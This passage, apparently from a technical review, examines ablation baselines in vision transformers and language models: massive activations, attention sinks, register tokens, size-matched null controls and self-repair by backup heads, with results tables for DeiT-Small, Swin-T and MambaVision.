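| LLaMA2-7B (language) | Average accuracy on five tasks | 68.95% | 36.75% | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B (language) | Average accuracy on five tasks | 71.94% | 37.50% | 71.92% |
| CLIP ViT-L (vision) | ImageNet accuracy | 75.5% | 59.8% | 75.5% |

One experiment on CLIP changed only the two largest of more than 200,000 activations in the stream at layer 13. Zeroing them lowered accuracy by 15.7 points, while fixing them at their means caused no measurable loss. The later layers depend on these activations being large, but not on their varying. A researcher who used only zero ablation might wrongly conclude that they carry essential information about the image.

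Not every vision transformer has massive activations. Sun and colleagues found them in ViT-L models from CLIP and DINOv2 (which was trained on images without labels), with fewer than four per image. They occur in fixed channels and, unlike in language models, appear only in the later layers. The ViT-L from MAE, which learned by reconstructing hidden patches, has none, but one of its channels is large at every token. That channel may pose the same problem for zero ablation if its value also changes little between images.

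As a control in the language models, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, which did no harm. This rules out the number of overwritten values as the cause. It doesn't separate the effect of size from that of content, because zeroing a value of 0.2 is a far smaller disturbance than zeroing one of 2,557. Replacing the large activations with their mean is more informative, because it shows directly that a constant is enough to preserve performance.

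*Outliers by Design*, a student symposium abstract by Mihovch, reports a similar contrast inside the MLP layers of ViT-Base. Zeroing the inputs to the nonlinearity that were more than three standard deviations from the mean lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 42.4%, while zeroing an equal share of randomly chosen inputs made little difference. This control has the same weakness, because outliers are usually further from zero than randomly chosen values. The channels' averages also differ by as much as 97 units within one block, so zero must be an extreme value for some channels.

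### What happens to attention without the constant

Massive activations matter mainly because they affect attention. In LLaMA2-7B, layer normalisation turns a token with a massive activation into a vector dominated by two channels, whatever the text. Most attention in the later layers goes to such tokens. Sun and colleagues found that these tokens' contributions to the attention output are nearly identical for every receiving token and very similar across texts, so they act as an added bias. Researchers call tokens that attract attention like this attention sinks, and *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reviews evidence for them in the middle and late layers of large pretrained transformers.

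A head's attention weights must sum to one, so removing a sink changes every other weight. For example, a head might give 80% of its attention to the sink and 20% to the other 196 tokens together. If zeroing the massive activation reduces the sink's attention to that of an average patch, the other tokens' share rises from 20% to about 99.5%. The head then adds their content to the stream at almost five times the usual strength and no longer adds the constant it used to add. If many heads in later layers use the same sink, zeroing that one activation disrupts all of them.

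To test the bias explanation, Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 language model in which every head had an extra learned key and value, so that it could attend to a built-in constant. This model performed as well as the standard one and developed no massive activations. They did not repeat the experiment on larger models or vision transformers.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) concludes from experiments on language models that massive activations and attention sinks occur together largely because of how modern transformers are built. Removing a massive activation may therefore disrupt attention differently in different architectures, and the effect in other vision transformers may not be the same size as in CLIP.

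### When mean ablation also removes the constant

Inserting the mean did no harm in CLIP partly because the experimenters put it exactly where the massive activation was. In CLIP and DINOv2, massive activations always occur in the same channels, but at different patches in different images.

An ordinary mean ablation doesn't preserve a large value that appears at different patches in different images. Suppose an MLP layer writes 100 into one channel at one of 196 patches and 0 at the others, and every patch is equally likely to get the 100. The average at each position is then 100/196, or about 0.5. Mean ablation writes 0.5 at all 196 patches, so it removes the large value almost as completely as zero ablation does. The test would probably show large damage, even though the value was 100 in every image and only its position varied.

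Resampling keeps the large value but puts it at the patch where it occurs in the other image. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work showing that high-magnitude activations in vision transformers often belong to background or register-like tokens. After resampling, the large value may land on the cat's face instead of the wall behind it. Layer normalisation would then suppress most of that patch's content in later layers. Resampling should still do less damage than the mean here, because the later heads keep a constant to attend to, but nobody seems to have tested this.

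The problem should be concentrated in a few components. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traces the high-norm tokens in CLIP, DINOv2 and other models to a sparse set of neurons. An MLP layer containing these neurons may rank near the top by ablation damage, even if most of the damage comes from losing something close to a fixed bias.

One remedy is to run two tests. In the first, the experimenter ablates the component but restores the large values at their original patches, so any damage comes from the rest of the component's output. In the second, the experimenter replaces only the large values with their means, so any damage comes from losing the variation in those values.

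### Register tokens

Register tokens give the constant a fixed position. Darcet and colleagues proposed them in 2023 as extra learned tokens, added to the patch and class tokens, that don't correspond to any part of the image. They found that training with registers produces smoother attention maps and suggested that registers collect global information about the image.

Sun and colleagues examined DINOv2 models with four registers. In the largest, ViT-G, the massive activations had moved from the patches to the third register, which received most of the class token's attention in the last layer. They replaced all four registers, after every layer, with their averages over 10,000 training images. ImageNet accuracy went from 81.9% to 81.7% in ViT-S, from 84.8% to 85.0% in ViT-B and from 86.3% to 86.2% in ViT-L, and stayed at 87.0% in ViT-G.

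They conclude that registers act as learned biases, contrary to the idea that registers collect global information. The evidence is strong for classification, since the result held in four models with the registers fixed at every layer. It doesn't rule out that registers contain image information, because the class token can gather the same information directly from the patches, and another task might use the registers differently. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* still associates register-like tokens with organising global semantic structure, so the field has not settled on the bias account.

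With registers, ablation can use a separate mean for each position. The third register is always in the same place, so its average preserves the large value. A mean pooled over all tokens would divide that value by more than 200 and spread it over the patches. Per-position means don't work this way in models without registers unless someone modifies them. Jiang and colleagues used the neurons they had identified to reduce the artifacts without retraining, which could make existing models easier to ablate as well.

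### Four replacements on ViT-Base

Massive activations are an extreme case, and a typical head may have almost no constant part. In 2024, Pochinkov and colleagues compared baselines more broadly by ablating randomly chosen attention neurons in ViT-Base, in steps of 10% of the total, using three random seeds. The unmodified model classified 80.32% of their 1,000 ImageNet images correctly, with a loss of 0.77.

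| Replacement | Accuracy, 50% ablated | Loss, 50% ablated | Accuracy, 90% ablated | Loss, 90% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 48.65% ± 2.54 | 2.46 | 0.50% | 6.99 |
| Mean | 48.65% ± 5.38 | 2.47 | 0.17% | 7.07 |
| Peak | 47.72% ± 3.58 | 2.52 | 0.20% | 7.10 |
| Output on random pixels | 39.29% ± 1.84 | 3.22 | 0.37% | 7.13 |

With half the neurons ablated, the results for the three replacement constants are within a point of each other, and the spread between seeds is several times larger. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the damage in ViT-Base depends almost entirely on which neurons they removed. Replacing neurons with their activations from random-pixel images did more harm, with a drop about nine points larger than with zero or the mean.

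The results at 90% are not useful for comparing baselines, because all four ablated models have a higher loss than a classifier that gives every class the same probability (ln 1,000, or about 6.91).

The experiment was not designed to study heads and provides little evidence about them. ViT-Base has 9,216 attention neurons, 64 in each of its 144 heads. Ablating a random half leaves each head with about 32 neurons, and the chance that any head loses all 64 is negligible. The experiment therefore measures the effect of damaging every head at once. Removing one head completely would instead leave the other 143 intact, and they might compensate for the loss.

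The tie between zero and mean ablation is also unsurprising if most attention neurons average near zero, as they do in the language model RoBERTa. Pochinkov and colleagues left out MLP neurons because their activation function favours positive values. The result therefore does not justify treating the two methods as interchangeable for MLP layers, or for the few heads that have a large constant part.

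A sample of 1,000 images is large enough to measure a 32-point drop in accuracy, but not the effect of ablating most single components. When accuracy is near 50%, an estimate of accuracy on all of ImageNet from 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points. In MambaVision-T, ablating one mixing module lowers accuracy by 0.34 points on average, which is three or four images out of 1,000.

The head's output on random pixels, which contain no objects, edges or surfaces, may differ from anything it produces on photographs, so the extra nine points don't show how much harm resampling from real images would do.

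The same study suggests that a ranking of baselines may not hold in other settings. With half of RoBERTa's neurons ablated, peak ablation left the highest accuracy (52.55%, against 51.10% for the mean and 48.69% for zero). With 90% ablated, the order reversed, with accuracies of 6.37% for the peak, 10.46% for the mean and 11.20% for zero.

### Mean against resample ablation in MambaVision

Kousar and Zia compared mean ablation with resampling, which substitutes activations from real images. They ablated each of the twelve mixing modules in MambaVision-T on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For resampling, they drew each replacement from a bank of 256 images and repeated the test with three random seeds per module.

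The modules ranked in almost the same order under mean replacement and resampling, with a rank correlation of 0.96, and removing the first attention module of the third stage did the most damage under both. After correction for multiple tests, resampling did significantly more damage than mean replacement in seven of the twelve modules and significantly less in none.

Resampling did an average of 0.18 points more damage than mean ablation (95% interval 0.16 to 0.21), or about 0.52 points compared with 0.34. Its disturbance was also 1.4 times as large. If damage grew in proportion to the size of the disturbance, that difference alone would raise 0.34 to 0.48. If damage grew with the square of the size, the expected damage would be 0.68, which is more than the observed 0.52. The larger disturbance could therefore explain most or all of the gap, so the comparison gives little evidence that the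 other image's content did much harm of its own.

The agreement between mean and resample ablation is good evidence that a researcher who only wants to rank modules in MambaVision-T can use either method. It is weaker evidence about other models, because it comes from only twelve modules and removing any one of them does little damage. It is not evidence about zero ablation, because the mean and a resampled activation both keep the constant part of the output, which zero ablation removes. If later layers depend on that constant, the two methods should agree closely.

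Zero and mean ablation can lead to different conclusions about which component matters most. An informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a language model, measured how much each of several heads in layer 12 contributed to a feature that responds to repeated words. Zeroing head 3 reduced the feature's activation by 57%, far more than zeroing any other reported head. Replacing head 3's output with its mean increased the activation by 7%. Under mean ablation, head 2 had the largest effect, a 14% increase, although zeroing it had almost no effect.

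The experiment measured one feature in one layer of one model, so it can't show how common such reversals are. The zero-ablation result alone would have supported the claim that head 3 drives the feature, but the mean-ablation result suggests that the feature depended on the head's constant output and not on what the head computed for the particular text.

### Means from the wrong images

In mean ablation, if the reference set's mean m_r differs from the true mean m on the test images, the expected squared disturbance grows by (m_r − m)². This offset is unrelated to what the component computed for the current image, and zero ablation introduces the same kind of error.

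Kousar and Zia tested this by running MambaVision-T on 384 × 384 images instead of the usual 224 × 224. They also enlarged its attention windows to cover all the tokens, a setting not used in its training. They then mean-ablated each module twice, once with means recomputed at 384 pixels and once with the means from 224 pixels.

The outcome was the content effect, the extra damage from a real ablation compared with a scrambled disturbance of the same size. On 10,000 images, it averaged 0.23 points (95% interval 0.13 to 0.33) with the correct means, but −0.005 points (−0.10 to 0.09) with the old means. A researcher who reused the old means would have concluded that, on average, the modules' content made no difference beyond the size of the disturbance.

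Kousar and Zia explain that the wrong mean adds an off-distribution offset to both the real and the scrambled disturbance, which hides the difference between them. The same error could arise whenever the reference images differ from the test images in cropping, colour normalisation or subject matter. It is easy to miss because the code runs normally and the means look plausible. In a plain ablation without a scrambled control, the offset would more likely exaggerate a module's importance than hide an effect.

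Resampling has a similar weakness, since activations from the wrong kind of image have the wrong average. The random-pixel replacement in ViT-Base is an extreme example.

The evidence on vision models still has a large gap. Sun and colleagues' 2024 study compares zero with the mean for a few activations, Pochinkov and colleagues compare constants with random-pixel outputs for random sets of neurons, and Kousar and Zia compare the mean with resampling for whole modules. None of them tests all four baselines (zero, mean, resample and noise) on every attention head and MLP layer of one vision transformer. For ViT-Base, that would take 156 components × 4 baselines = 624 passes over the test images, plus repeats for the two random baselines.

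## Separating lost content from the size of the disturbance

To find out how much of an ablation's damage depends on what the component computed, Kousar and Zia compare it with the damage from a scrambled disturbance of the same size at the same place. They call this control a size-matched null.

### Building the null

Mean ablation of a block with output x and average output x̄ adds Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream. For the null, Kousar and Zia shuffle the channels of Δ and add the result at the same point, leaving x where it is. With Π for the shuffle, the block's output becomes

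ablation: x + Δ = x̄
null: x + ΠΔ

Suppose a block writes to three channels, with x = (5, 1, 2) and x̄ = (2, 1, 6). Then Δ = (−3, 0, 4), which has length 5. One possible shuffle, ΠΔ = (4, −3, 0), has the same length. The ablated output is (2, 1, 6), and the output under the null is (9, −2, 2).

Each shuffle stays the same for all images and tokens. A single shuffle might be unusually harmful or harmless by chance, so they run ten per block and average the results for each image. The content effect is

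C = (points of accuracy lost to the ablation) − (points lost to the null)

A positive C means that the real ablation does more damage.

The null doesn't remove x, so later layers may still be able to use it. In effect, C compares losing the image-dependent part of the output with keeping it and adding an error of the same size.

A variant, the sign-flip null, multiplies each channel of Δ by +1 or −1 at random without moving it, so large values stay in the channels where they normally occur. Channels multiplied by +1 get the real ablation, while those multiplied by −1 become 2x − x̄, which doubles their deviation from the mean. Because this null still removes the content of about half the channels, Kousar and Zia use it only to check the shuffled null.

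They ran the test on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with five models. DeiT-Small is a plain vision transformer with 12 attention layers. Swin-T also uses only attention, but computes it within windows and reduces resolution from stage to stage. The other three are the T, S and B sizes of MambaVision, the hybrid that Hatamizadeh and Kautz (2024) introduced.

The experiments ablated only whole attention and Mamba modules, so the results don't cover MLP layers or single heads. If the method were applied to a head, shuffling after the output projection would push the disturbance out of the subspace the head can write to. Shuffling before the projection would change the disturbance's length, so the experimenter would have to rescale it.

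### DeiT-Small, layer by layer

The unmodified DeiT-Small classifies 79.85% of the images correctly. Layer numbers in the table start at 0. The table gives the content effect in three metrics, and in all three a positive value means that the real ablation was worse. Log-probability is in nats (units of the natural logarithm), and rank is the average of log(1 + rank of the true class). An asterisk marks effects that remain significant after correction for 12 tests.

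| Layer | Points lost, ablation | Points lost, null | C, accuracy | C, log-probability | C, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 10.11 | −8.75* | −0.471* | −0.215* |
| 1 | 9.66 | 5.44 | +4.22* | +0.221* | +0.110* |
| 2 | 3.93 | 1.55 | +2.38* | +0.104* | +0.057* |
| 3 | 2.43 | 1.13 | +1.30* | +0.057* | +0.033* |
| 4 | 1.21 | 0.97 | +0.24* | −0.008* | +0.004* |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.12 | −0.02 | +0.004 | +0.002 |
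| 6 | 1.47 | 1.35 | +0.13 | −0.005* | +0.001 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 1.18 | −0.19 | −0.013* | −0.006* |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.99 | −0.08 | −0.013* | −0.002 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 | −0.019* | 0.000 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.41 | +0.35* | −0.028* | +0.004* |
| 11 | 0.60 | 1.58 | −0.98* | +0.001 | −0.055* |

Layer 1 shows the clearest content effect. Ablating it causes a drop of 9.66 points, while an equally large scrambled disturbance causes a drop of 5.44. The 4.22-point gap is far too large to come from the choice of images or shuffles, so the direction of the change must matter.

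The experiment doesn't support attributing 56% of the damage at layer 1 to the size of the disturbance and 44% to lost content. The null adds a false signal without removing the original, while the ablation removes the original, so the two may cause errors on different images for different reasons.

"Content" also has a narrow meaning here. Kousar and Zia point out that if later layers are unusually sensitive to the direction of the removed signal, that sensitivity counts as content too. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes language models as more sensitive to disturbances along some directions than along others.

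At layer 0 the pattern reverses. The ablation lowers accuracy by 1.36 points, while the null lowers it by 10.11. The content effect is negative because the network is very sensitive to disturbance at this layer, but much less so in the direction of the mean ablation. It doesn't mean that the layer's output harms the model, since removing that output lowers accuracy more than removing the output of seven of the other layers does.

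Kousar and Zia suggest that the fragility arises because shuffling can move large values into channels that are normally small. DeiT-Small may well have such values in its early layers. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that massive activations in another small vision transformer emerge in early layers and persist through the residual stream. The sign-flip null would be a good test of this explanation, but Kousar and Zia report it only for MambaVision-T.

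In layer 11, the last layer, the ablation causes a drop of 0.60 points and the null a drop of 1.58. Only one MLP layer, the final normalisation and the classifier come after the ablated component, and the real change evidently disrupts them less than a scrambled one does.

Layer 11 is still of some use, because 0.60 points is about 300 images. But the loss is small, which fits with *TOAST* (2024), where approximating the last layers of DeiT-Small only slightly reduced performance on ImageNet. The pooled mean is also an imperfect replacement for the class token, because part of Δ may be a fixed difference between the class token and the patches. If so, neither 0.60 nor 1.58 measures only the loss of image information.

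In layers 5 to 9, the two kinds of damage are within 0.2 points of each other, and no difference in accuracy is significant. From the ablation results alone, about a point per layer, a researcher could not tell whether the damage came from losing these layers' output or only from the disturbance. Layer 10, by contrast, ranks second to last by ablation damage but has the fourth-largest positive content effect, which makes up nearly half of its 0.76 points of damage.

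### When small damage passes for no content effect

A content effect that is not statistically significant may still be large, so Kousar and Zia also run an equivalence test. They average C over all of a model's blocks and call real and null damage equivalent if the 90% interval for this average lies within ±0.10 points. All three MambaVision models pass. The interval for MambaVision-T runs from −0.044 to +0.016.

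The test is easy to pass for a model that loses little when a block is ablated. Ablating one block of MambaVision-B causes an average loss of 0.106 points. Even if the nulls caused no loss, so that the whole loss depended on content, the average C would be 0.106, barely outside the margin. The nulls actually cause a loss of 0.069 points, about two thirds as much, which leaves a C of 0.037. If the nulls also caused two thirds as much loss as the ablations in DeiT-Small, where the average ablation loss is 2.10 points, C would be about 0.7, seven times the margin.

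Averaging also allows positive and negative effects to cancel. DeiT-Small has content effects from −8.75 to +4.22 points, but their average is only −0.11.

Kousar and Zia recognise both problems and add a measure that scales the content effects by the damage. With d_b for the accuracy lost to ablating block b, and v_b for the sampling variance of its content effect C_b, the content share is

R = √( Σ max(C_b² − v_b, 0) / Σ d_b² )

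where both sums run over the blocks of a model. Squaring stops the signs from cancelling, and subtracting v_b corrects for noise, which would otherwise inflate C_b². R is 0 if the nulls reproduce the damage of every block and 1 if the content effects are as large overall as the damage.

| Model | Mean damage per block (points) | Average C (points) | R in accuracy (95% interval) | R in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
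| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.11 | 0.91 (0.88 to 0.94) | 0.97 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.07 | 0.24 (0.22 to 0.26) | 0.37 |
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.02 | 0.20 (0.06 to 0.31) | 0.06 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.42 (0.25 to 0.61) | 0.16 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.04 | 0.25 (0.00 to 0.46) | 0.39 |

When measured by accuracy, the hybrids' content shares are similar to Swin-T's, so the main difference between them is that ablating a single MambaVision block does so little damage. The hybrids' estimates are also much less certain. Sampling noise alone would produce an uncorrected share of about 0.32 in MambaVision-B, more than the 0.25 in the table.

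Small ablation effects are hard to measure in language models too. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, removed one direction from the output of each head and measured the effect separately on each half of their texts. Across heads, the two sets of results correlated at 0.80 in GPT-2 but only 0.42 in Pythia-160M.

The large gap in R between DeiT-Small and Swin-T depends heavily on the first block of each model. R squares the content effects, so a null that does too much damage counts the same as one that does too little. In layer 0 of DeiT-Small, the null does far more damage than the ablation, and this layer supplies about 74% of the model's summed squared content effects. In Swin-T, the first block accounts for 70% of the squared damage but has only a small content effect. When R is recalculated from the published block-by-block results without the first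 block, it falls from 0.91 to about 0.46 for DeiT-Small and rises from 0.24 to about 0.43 for Swin-T, which leaves the two models almost level. A high R therefore doesn't mean that most of the ablation damage comes from lost content.

### A top-ranked block

L2B4, the first attention module of the third stage, is at the top of MambaVision-T's ranking. The model loses 1.13 points when this block is mean-ablated, and it would rank as the model's most important block in an ordinary ablation study.

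The shuffled null causes a drop of 1.29 points, with a standard deviation of 0.08 across shuffles, and the sign-flip null causes a drop of 1.35. Both drops are slightly larger than the real ablation's, although neither difference is significant after correction for multiple tests. A disturbance unrelated to what L2B4 computed would therefore also have put L2B4 at the top of the ranking.

Kousar and Zia attribute the ranking to position. Ablating L2B4 causes the largest disturbance of any block, about 30% of the residual stream's length. Among the six attention modules, null damage rises almost exactly in a straight line with this relative size. But size doesn't fully explain the damage. The disturbances at L2B5 (attention) and L2B1 (Mamba) are both about 19% of the stream's length, yet ablating L2B5 causes a drop of 0.58 points and ablating L2B1 a drop of only 0.08.

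The stream is thus several times more sensitive at the attention modules. The experiment can't show whether this is due to attention itself or to depth, because all the Mamba modules come before the attention modules within each stage of MambaVision.

The damage of 1.13 points is still real, and it is the relevant number for someone who wants to replace L2B4 with a constant to save computation. The null only undermines using that number to infer what the block computes. The null also doesn't show that L2B4 computes nothing useful, since removing it together with the other attention modules does far more damage than their separate losses would predict.

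The ablation and the null could spoil the same number of images for different reasons. The ablation could spoil one set by removing evidence, while the null spoils a different set by adding errors. Comparing which images change under each would help settle this. If they were mostly the same, general fragility would be a more convincing explanation.

Ablation and null may also agree simply because the disturbance is very small. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) describes a plateau in that language model, where the output hardly changes until a disturbance reaches a certain size. If MambaVision has a similar plateau, any small disturbance would do little damage, and agreement between ablation and null at the blocks with the smallest disturbances would be weak evidence about their content.

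### When the null is itself unusual

The shuffled null keeps the size of Δ but may still produce an off-distribution activation. This is most likely when a few channels contain most of Δ, because shuffling then puts very large values into channels that normally have small ones.

The relevant concentration is that of Δ, which can differ from that of the output. In the attention modules of MambaVision-T's third stage, the strongest channel of the output is 5 to 9 times as large as the median channel. In Δ it is only about twice as large, because most of the outlier is the same on every image and subtracting the output from the mean removes it. In the network's last stage, however, the strongest channel of Δ is 7 to 13 times as large as the median, and the top 1% of channels hold 11% to 29% of Δ's squared length.

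The sign-flip null avoids the problem by leaving large values in place. In MambaVision-T, it ranks the blocks similarly to the shuffled null (correlation 0.91), and the average content effect is again close to zero (−0.005 points). This is good evidence that unrealistic shuffles don't explain the result for this model.

Shuffling Δ doesn't settle whether lost content or the size of the disturbance causes the effect in plain vision transformers such as CLIP and DINOv2. The massive activations that Sun and colleagues found in these models change position, so the mean can't cancel them. If an ablated block writes such a value, Δ at that patch will consist almost entirely of one huge number, and shuffling will move that number to an ordinary channel.

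Matching the length of Δ also does not control its effect on the length of the residual stream. Ablation usually shortens the stream because it subtracts something the stream already contains, while a shuffled Δ usually lengthens it because the two are nearly perpendicular. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) suggests that this difference matters. It compared equally large disturbances to the internal state of the language model Pythia-410M, some of which changed the state's angle and others its length. Restoring the original attention outputs undid 28.4% of the damage from changes of angle but only 15.2% of the damage from changes of length. Restoring layer normalisation undid 13.7% and 29.9% respectively.

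The estimated content effect also depends on the number of shuffles. With one shuffle, the first block of Swin-T seemed to have an effect of +1.65 points. With ten, the estimate fell to +0.32, which Kousar and Zia count as significant. But the null damage at this block has a standard deviation of 1.32 points across shuffles, so the average of ten has a standard error of about 0.42, larger than the effect. Their interval of 0.08 to 0.57 accounts only for the choice of images, so the effect may well be zero. Layers 0 and 1 of DeiT-Small don't have this problem, because their null damage varies by only about 0.3 points.

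Content effects also depend on the test images. When Kousar and Zia added Gaussian noise to 10,000 of the photographs, the first Mamba module of MambaVision-T had a content effect of +4.07 points, compared with +0.08 on clean images. The content effect of L2B4 was −4.02 points on the noisy images. They used means from clean images for this test, and the wrong reference set can distort the comparison, as with the 384-pixel images. Even so, near-equivalence on clean photographs does not guarantee near-equivalence on noisy ones.

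### Accuracy, log-probability and rank

The choice of metric can reverse the sign of a content effect. In MambaVision-T, ablating the last attention module, L3B3, lowers accuracy by 0.19 points more than its null does. But the null lowers the log-probability of the true class by 0.066 nats more than the ablation does. Across the model's 12 blocks, the rank correlation between content effects in accuracy and in log-probability is only 0.06.

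Kousar and Zia attribute the disagreement to changes in confidence. MambaVision-T assigns its top class an average probability of only 0.61, although its accuracy is 82.2%. They trace this gap to training with softened labels and mixed images. A change that makes such a model more confident can raise the log-probability on the many images it gets right while turning a few correct predictions into wrong ones.

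The rank of the true class doesn't depend on the model's confidence, and the content effect of L3B3 is practically zero when measured by rank. The ablation and its null damage the ordering of the classes about equally and differ mainly in how confident they leave the model.

In DeiT-Small, the metrics agree for layers 0 to 3 but not for the last two layers. At layer 10, the ablation is worse in accuracy and rank, but the null is worse in log-probability. At layer 11, the null is clearly worse in accuracy and rank, but the two do not differ in log-probability.

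The content share, R, also depends on the metric. For the last two stages of Swin-T, which run at the same resolutions as MambaVision's mixing modules, R is 0.44 when measured by accuracy and 0.94 when measured by rank. For MambaVision-T, it is 0.20 and 0.06. The hybrid's content share is therefore just under half of Swin-T's by accuracy, but less than a tenth by rank.

### Similar controls in other models

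Kousar and Zia's paper is a recent preprint and seems not to have been independently replicated yet. They tested one released checkpoint per model, so nobody knows how much the content effects would vary between training runs. Testing a second plain vision transformer would be especially useful, because the large result at layer 0 comes from a single model and a single kind of null.

The closest comparison in other vision transformers concerns register tokens. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, zeroed the registers after every block of a small DINOv3 model, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 62.0% to 25.4%. Accuracy stayed within about 0.1 points of the original when they instead replaced the registers with means, noise with the same mean and variance as real registers, or registers from other images.

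Those controls show that the model doesn't need the image-specific values, but they disturb the patch features much less than zeroing does. Zeroing reduced the cosine similarity between the altered and original features to 0.58, whereas the other replacements left it at about 0.998. A disturbance as large as zeroing but in a scrambled direction would show whether zero is especially harmful or whether any change of that size causes similar harm.

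Studies of single heads more often control for the number of heads removed. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) compares mean-ablating selected heads with ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers. This controls for depth and number, but ablating a head that writes unusually long vectors could still do more damage than ablating a random one, whatever those vectors contain.

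Even this simpler control can change a conclusion. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) looks for heads that let text in a picture mislead the model. One test used a vision-language model and 3,166 questions at each of three difficulty levels. On the easy and medium levels, ablating the selected heads and ablating one random draw of heads from the same layers gave results that differed by at most five correct answers. On the hard level, ablating the selected heads gave 28 more correct answers.

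Controls that match the size of the disturbance exist for other kinds of model, where the direction removed mattered a great deal. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) removed one direction from the early layers of Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, and compared this with removing equally large amounts along 20 random directions. The measured effect was 15.2 points for the real direction and −1.9 ± 3.6 for the random ones.

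*Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) used a control that disturbed the model more than the intervention did. In PixArt-α, an image-generating transformer, information about the viewing direction lies mostly in a two-dimensional plane. Removing six other dimensions with at least as much variance changed the model's output almost four times as much as removing the plane, but later layers still held nearly all the information about viewing direction. Both studies tested directions that were expected to carry particular information, so they were more likely to find an effect than a test that ablates every layer in turn.

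Vision transformer studies could also use a null that is both realistic and matched in size. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* uses the difference between the activations of two randomly paired inputs as a control direction. For an attention layer, one could take the difference between its outputs on two other photographs and rescale it to the length of Δ. Large values would then mostly stay in their usual channels, and the disturbance would point in a direction along which the layer's output varies.

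## How later components compensate for a removed one

Removing an attention head may barely change a prediction even if the head strongly supported the right answer. Later parts of the network may replace what the head contributed, or they may stop cancelling its output. A size-matched null does not correct for this self-repair, because it leaves the head's output in the residual stream and later layers have nothing to replace.

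### The formula

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair for one component and one prediction as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct answer's logit when an experimenter ablates the component and recomputes everything after it. ΔDE is the change in the component's direct effect, with the final normalisation held at its original scale. If nothing later in the model responded to the ablation, the two would be equal and self-repair would be zero.

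Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit for "cat" and its replacement adds nothing, so the change in direct effect (ΔDE) is −3. If the logit falls by only 1, self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2, and the drop measured by the ablation is a third of the head's direct effect.

Self-repair is a net figure, like the indirect effect of +1 in the first section's toy network. If self-repair is negative for a component that supported the right answer, Rushing and Nanda call it downstream breakage, because later components got worse.

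Researchers studying language models often approximate ΔDE, the change in direct effect, by the negative of the original direct effect, because a head's output on unrelated text adds almost nothing to the correct word's logit. With images, this approximation can indicate self-repair where none occurred. Suppose a component adds 3 to the cat logit, and its replacement output, taken from another cat photograph, adds 2. The logit then falls by 1 without any response from later layers. The approximation gives a self-repair of 2, while the full formula gives 0. Replacing the output with a mean taken mostly over cat photographs would cause the same error.

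The formula also works poorly for early components. A head in layer 3 of ViT-Base that writes only to patch tokens has no direct effect, so the formula counts any damage from removing it as breakage, even if later heads replaced most of what it supplied. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that their results cover only the repair of direct effects.

Heads in the same layer cannot compensate for each other, because they all read the residual stream before any of them writes to it. If a head in the last layer of ViT-Base is removed, only that layer's MLP and the final normalisation can compensate.

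### Normalisation scales up what remains

The final normalisation divides the residual stream by its standard deviation, S. If an ablation shrinks this to S′, every remaining contribution grows by a factor of S/S′. For a head with nothing after it except the normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where "logit" is the value in the unmodified model. Suppose that value is 12, the head supplied 1 of it, and the ablation reduces S from 10 to 9.5. Then S/S′ is about 1.053, the first term is +0.63 and the second is −1.05. The logit falls by 0.42 instead of 1, so the normalisation has repaired 0.58. It would hide the loss completely if the stream shrank by the same proportion as the logit, for example if a head supplied 5% of the logit and its removal shortened the stream by 5%.

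Removing the head's output shortens the stream when the output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. If the stream has length 10, the output has length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.5, removing the output leaves a squared length of 100 − 2 × 10 × 1 × 0.5 + 1 = 91, or a length of 9.54. Adding a resampled output of length 1 that is perpendicular to what remains raises the length only to 9.59.

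Rushing and Nanda tested this on a head in Pythia-160M, a language model, using the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The scale S fell on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across several language models, normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough, because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get a usable average. They also describe the 30% as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity.

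Apart from small bias terms, this kind of repair only rescales an image classifier's logits, so it affects the true-class logit and log-probability but not top-1 accuracy or the rank of the true class. Normalisations inside the network can also affect accuracy, because they change the balance of what later layers compute.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known case of self-repair. The paper examines how GPT-2 small, a language model, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Three heads, called name movers, attend from the end of the sentence to the correct name and raise its logit. On average, the model's logit for the correct name is 3.56 higher than for the other name.

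Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the name movers at once, expecting to break the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they searched again for heads with a direct effect on the answer, they found new ones and called the eight strongest backup name movers. Four of the eight closely resembled the original name movers. The others were more varied, and one mainly copied the wrong name.

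A backup head can be active before the ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which finds backups through joint removal, reports one that already attends to the correct name in the unmodified model. That head's contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 once the name movers are removed.

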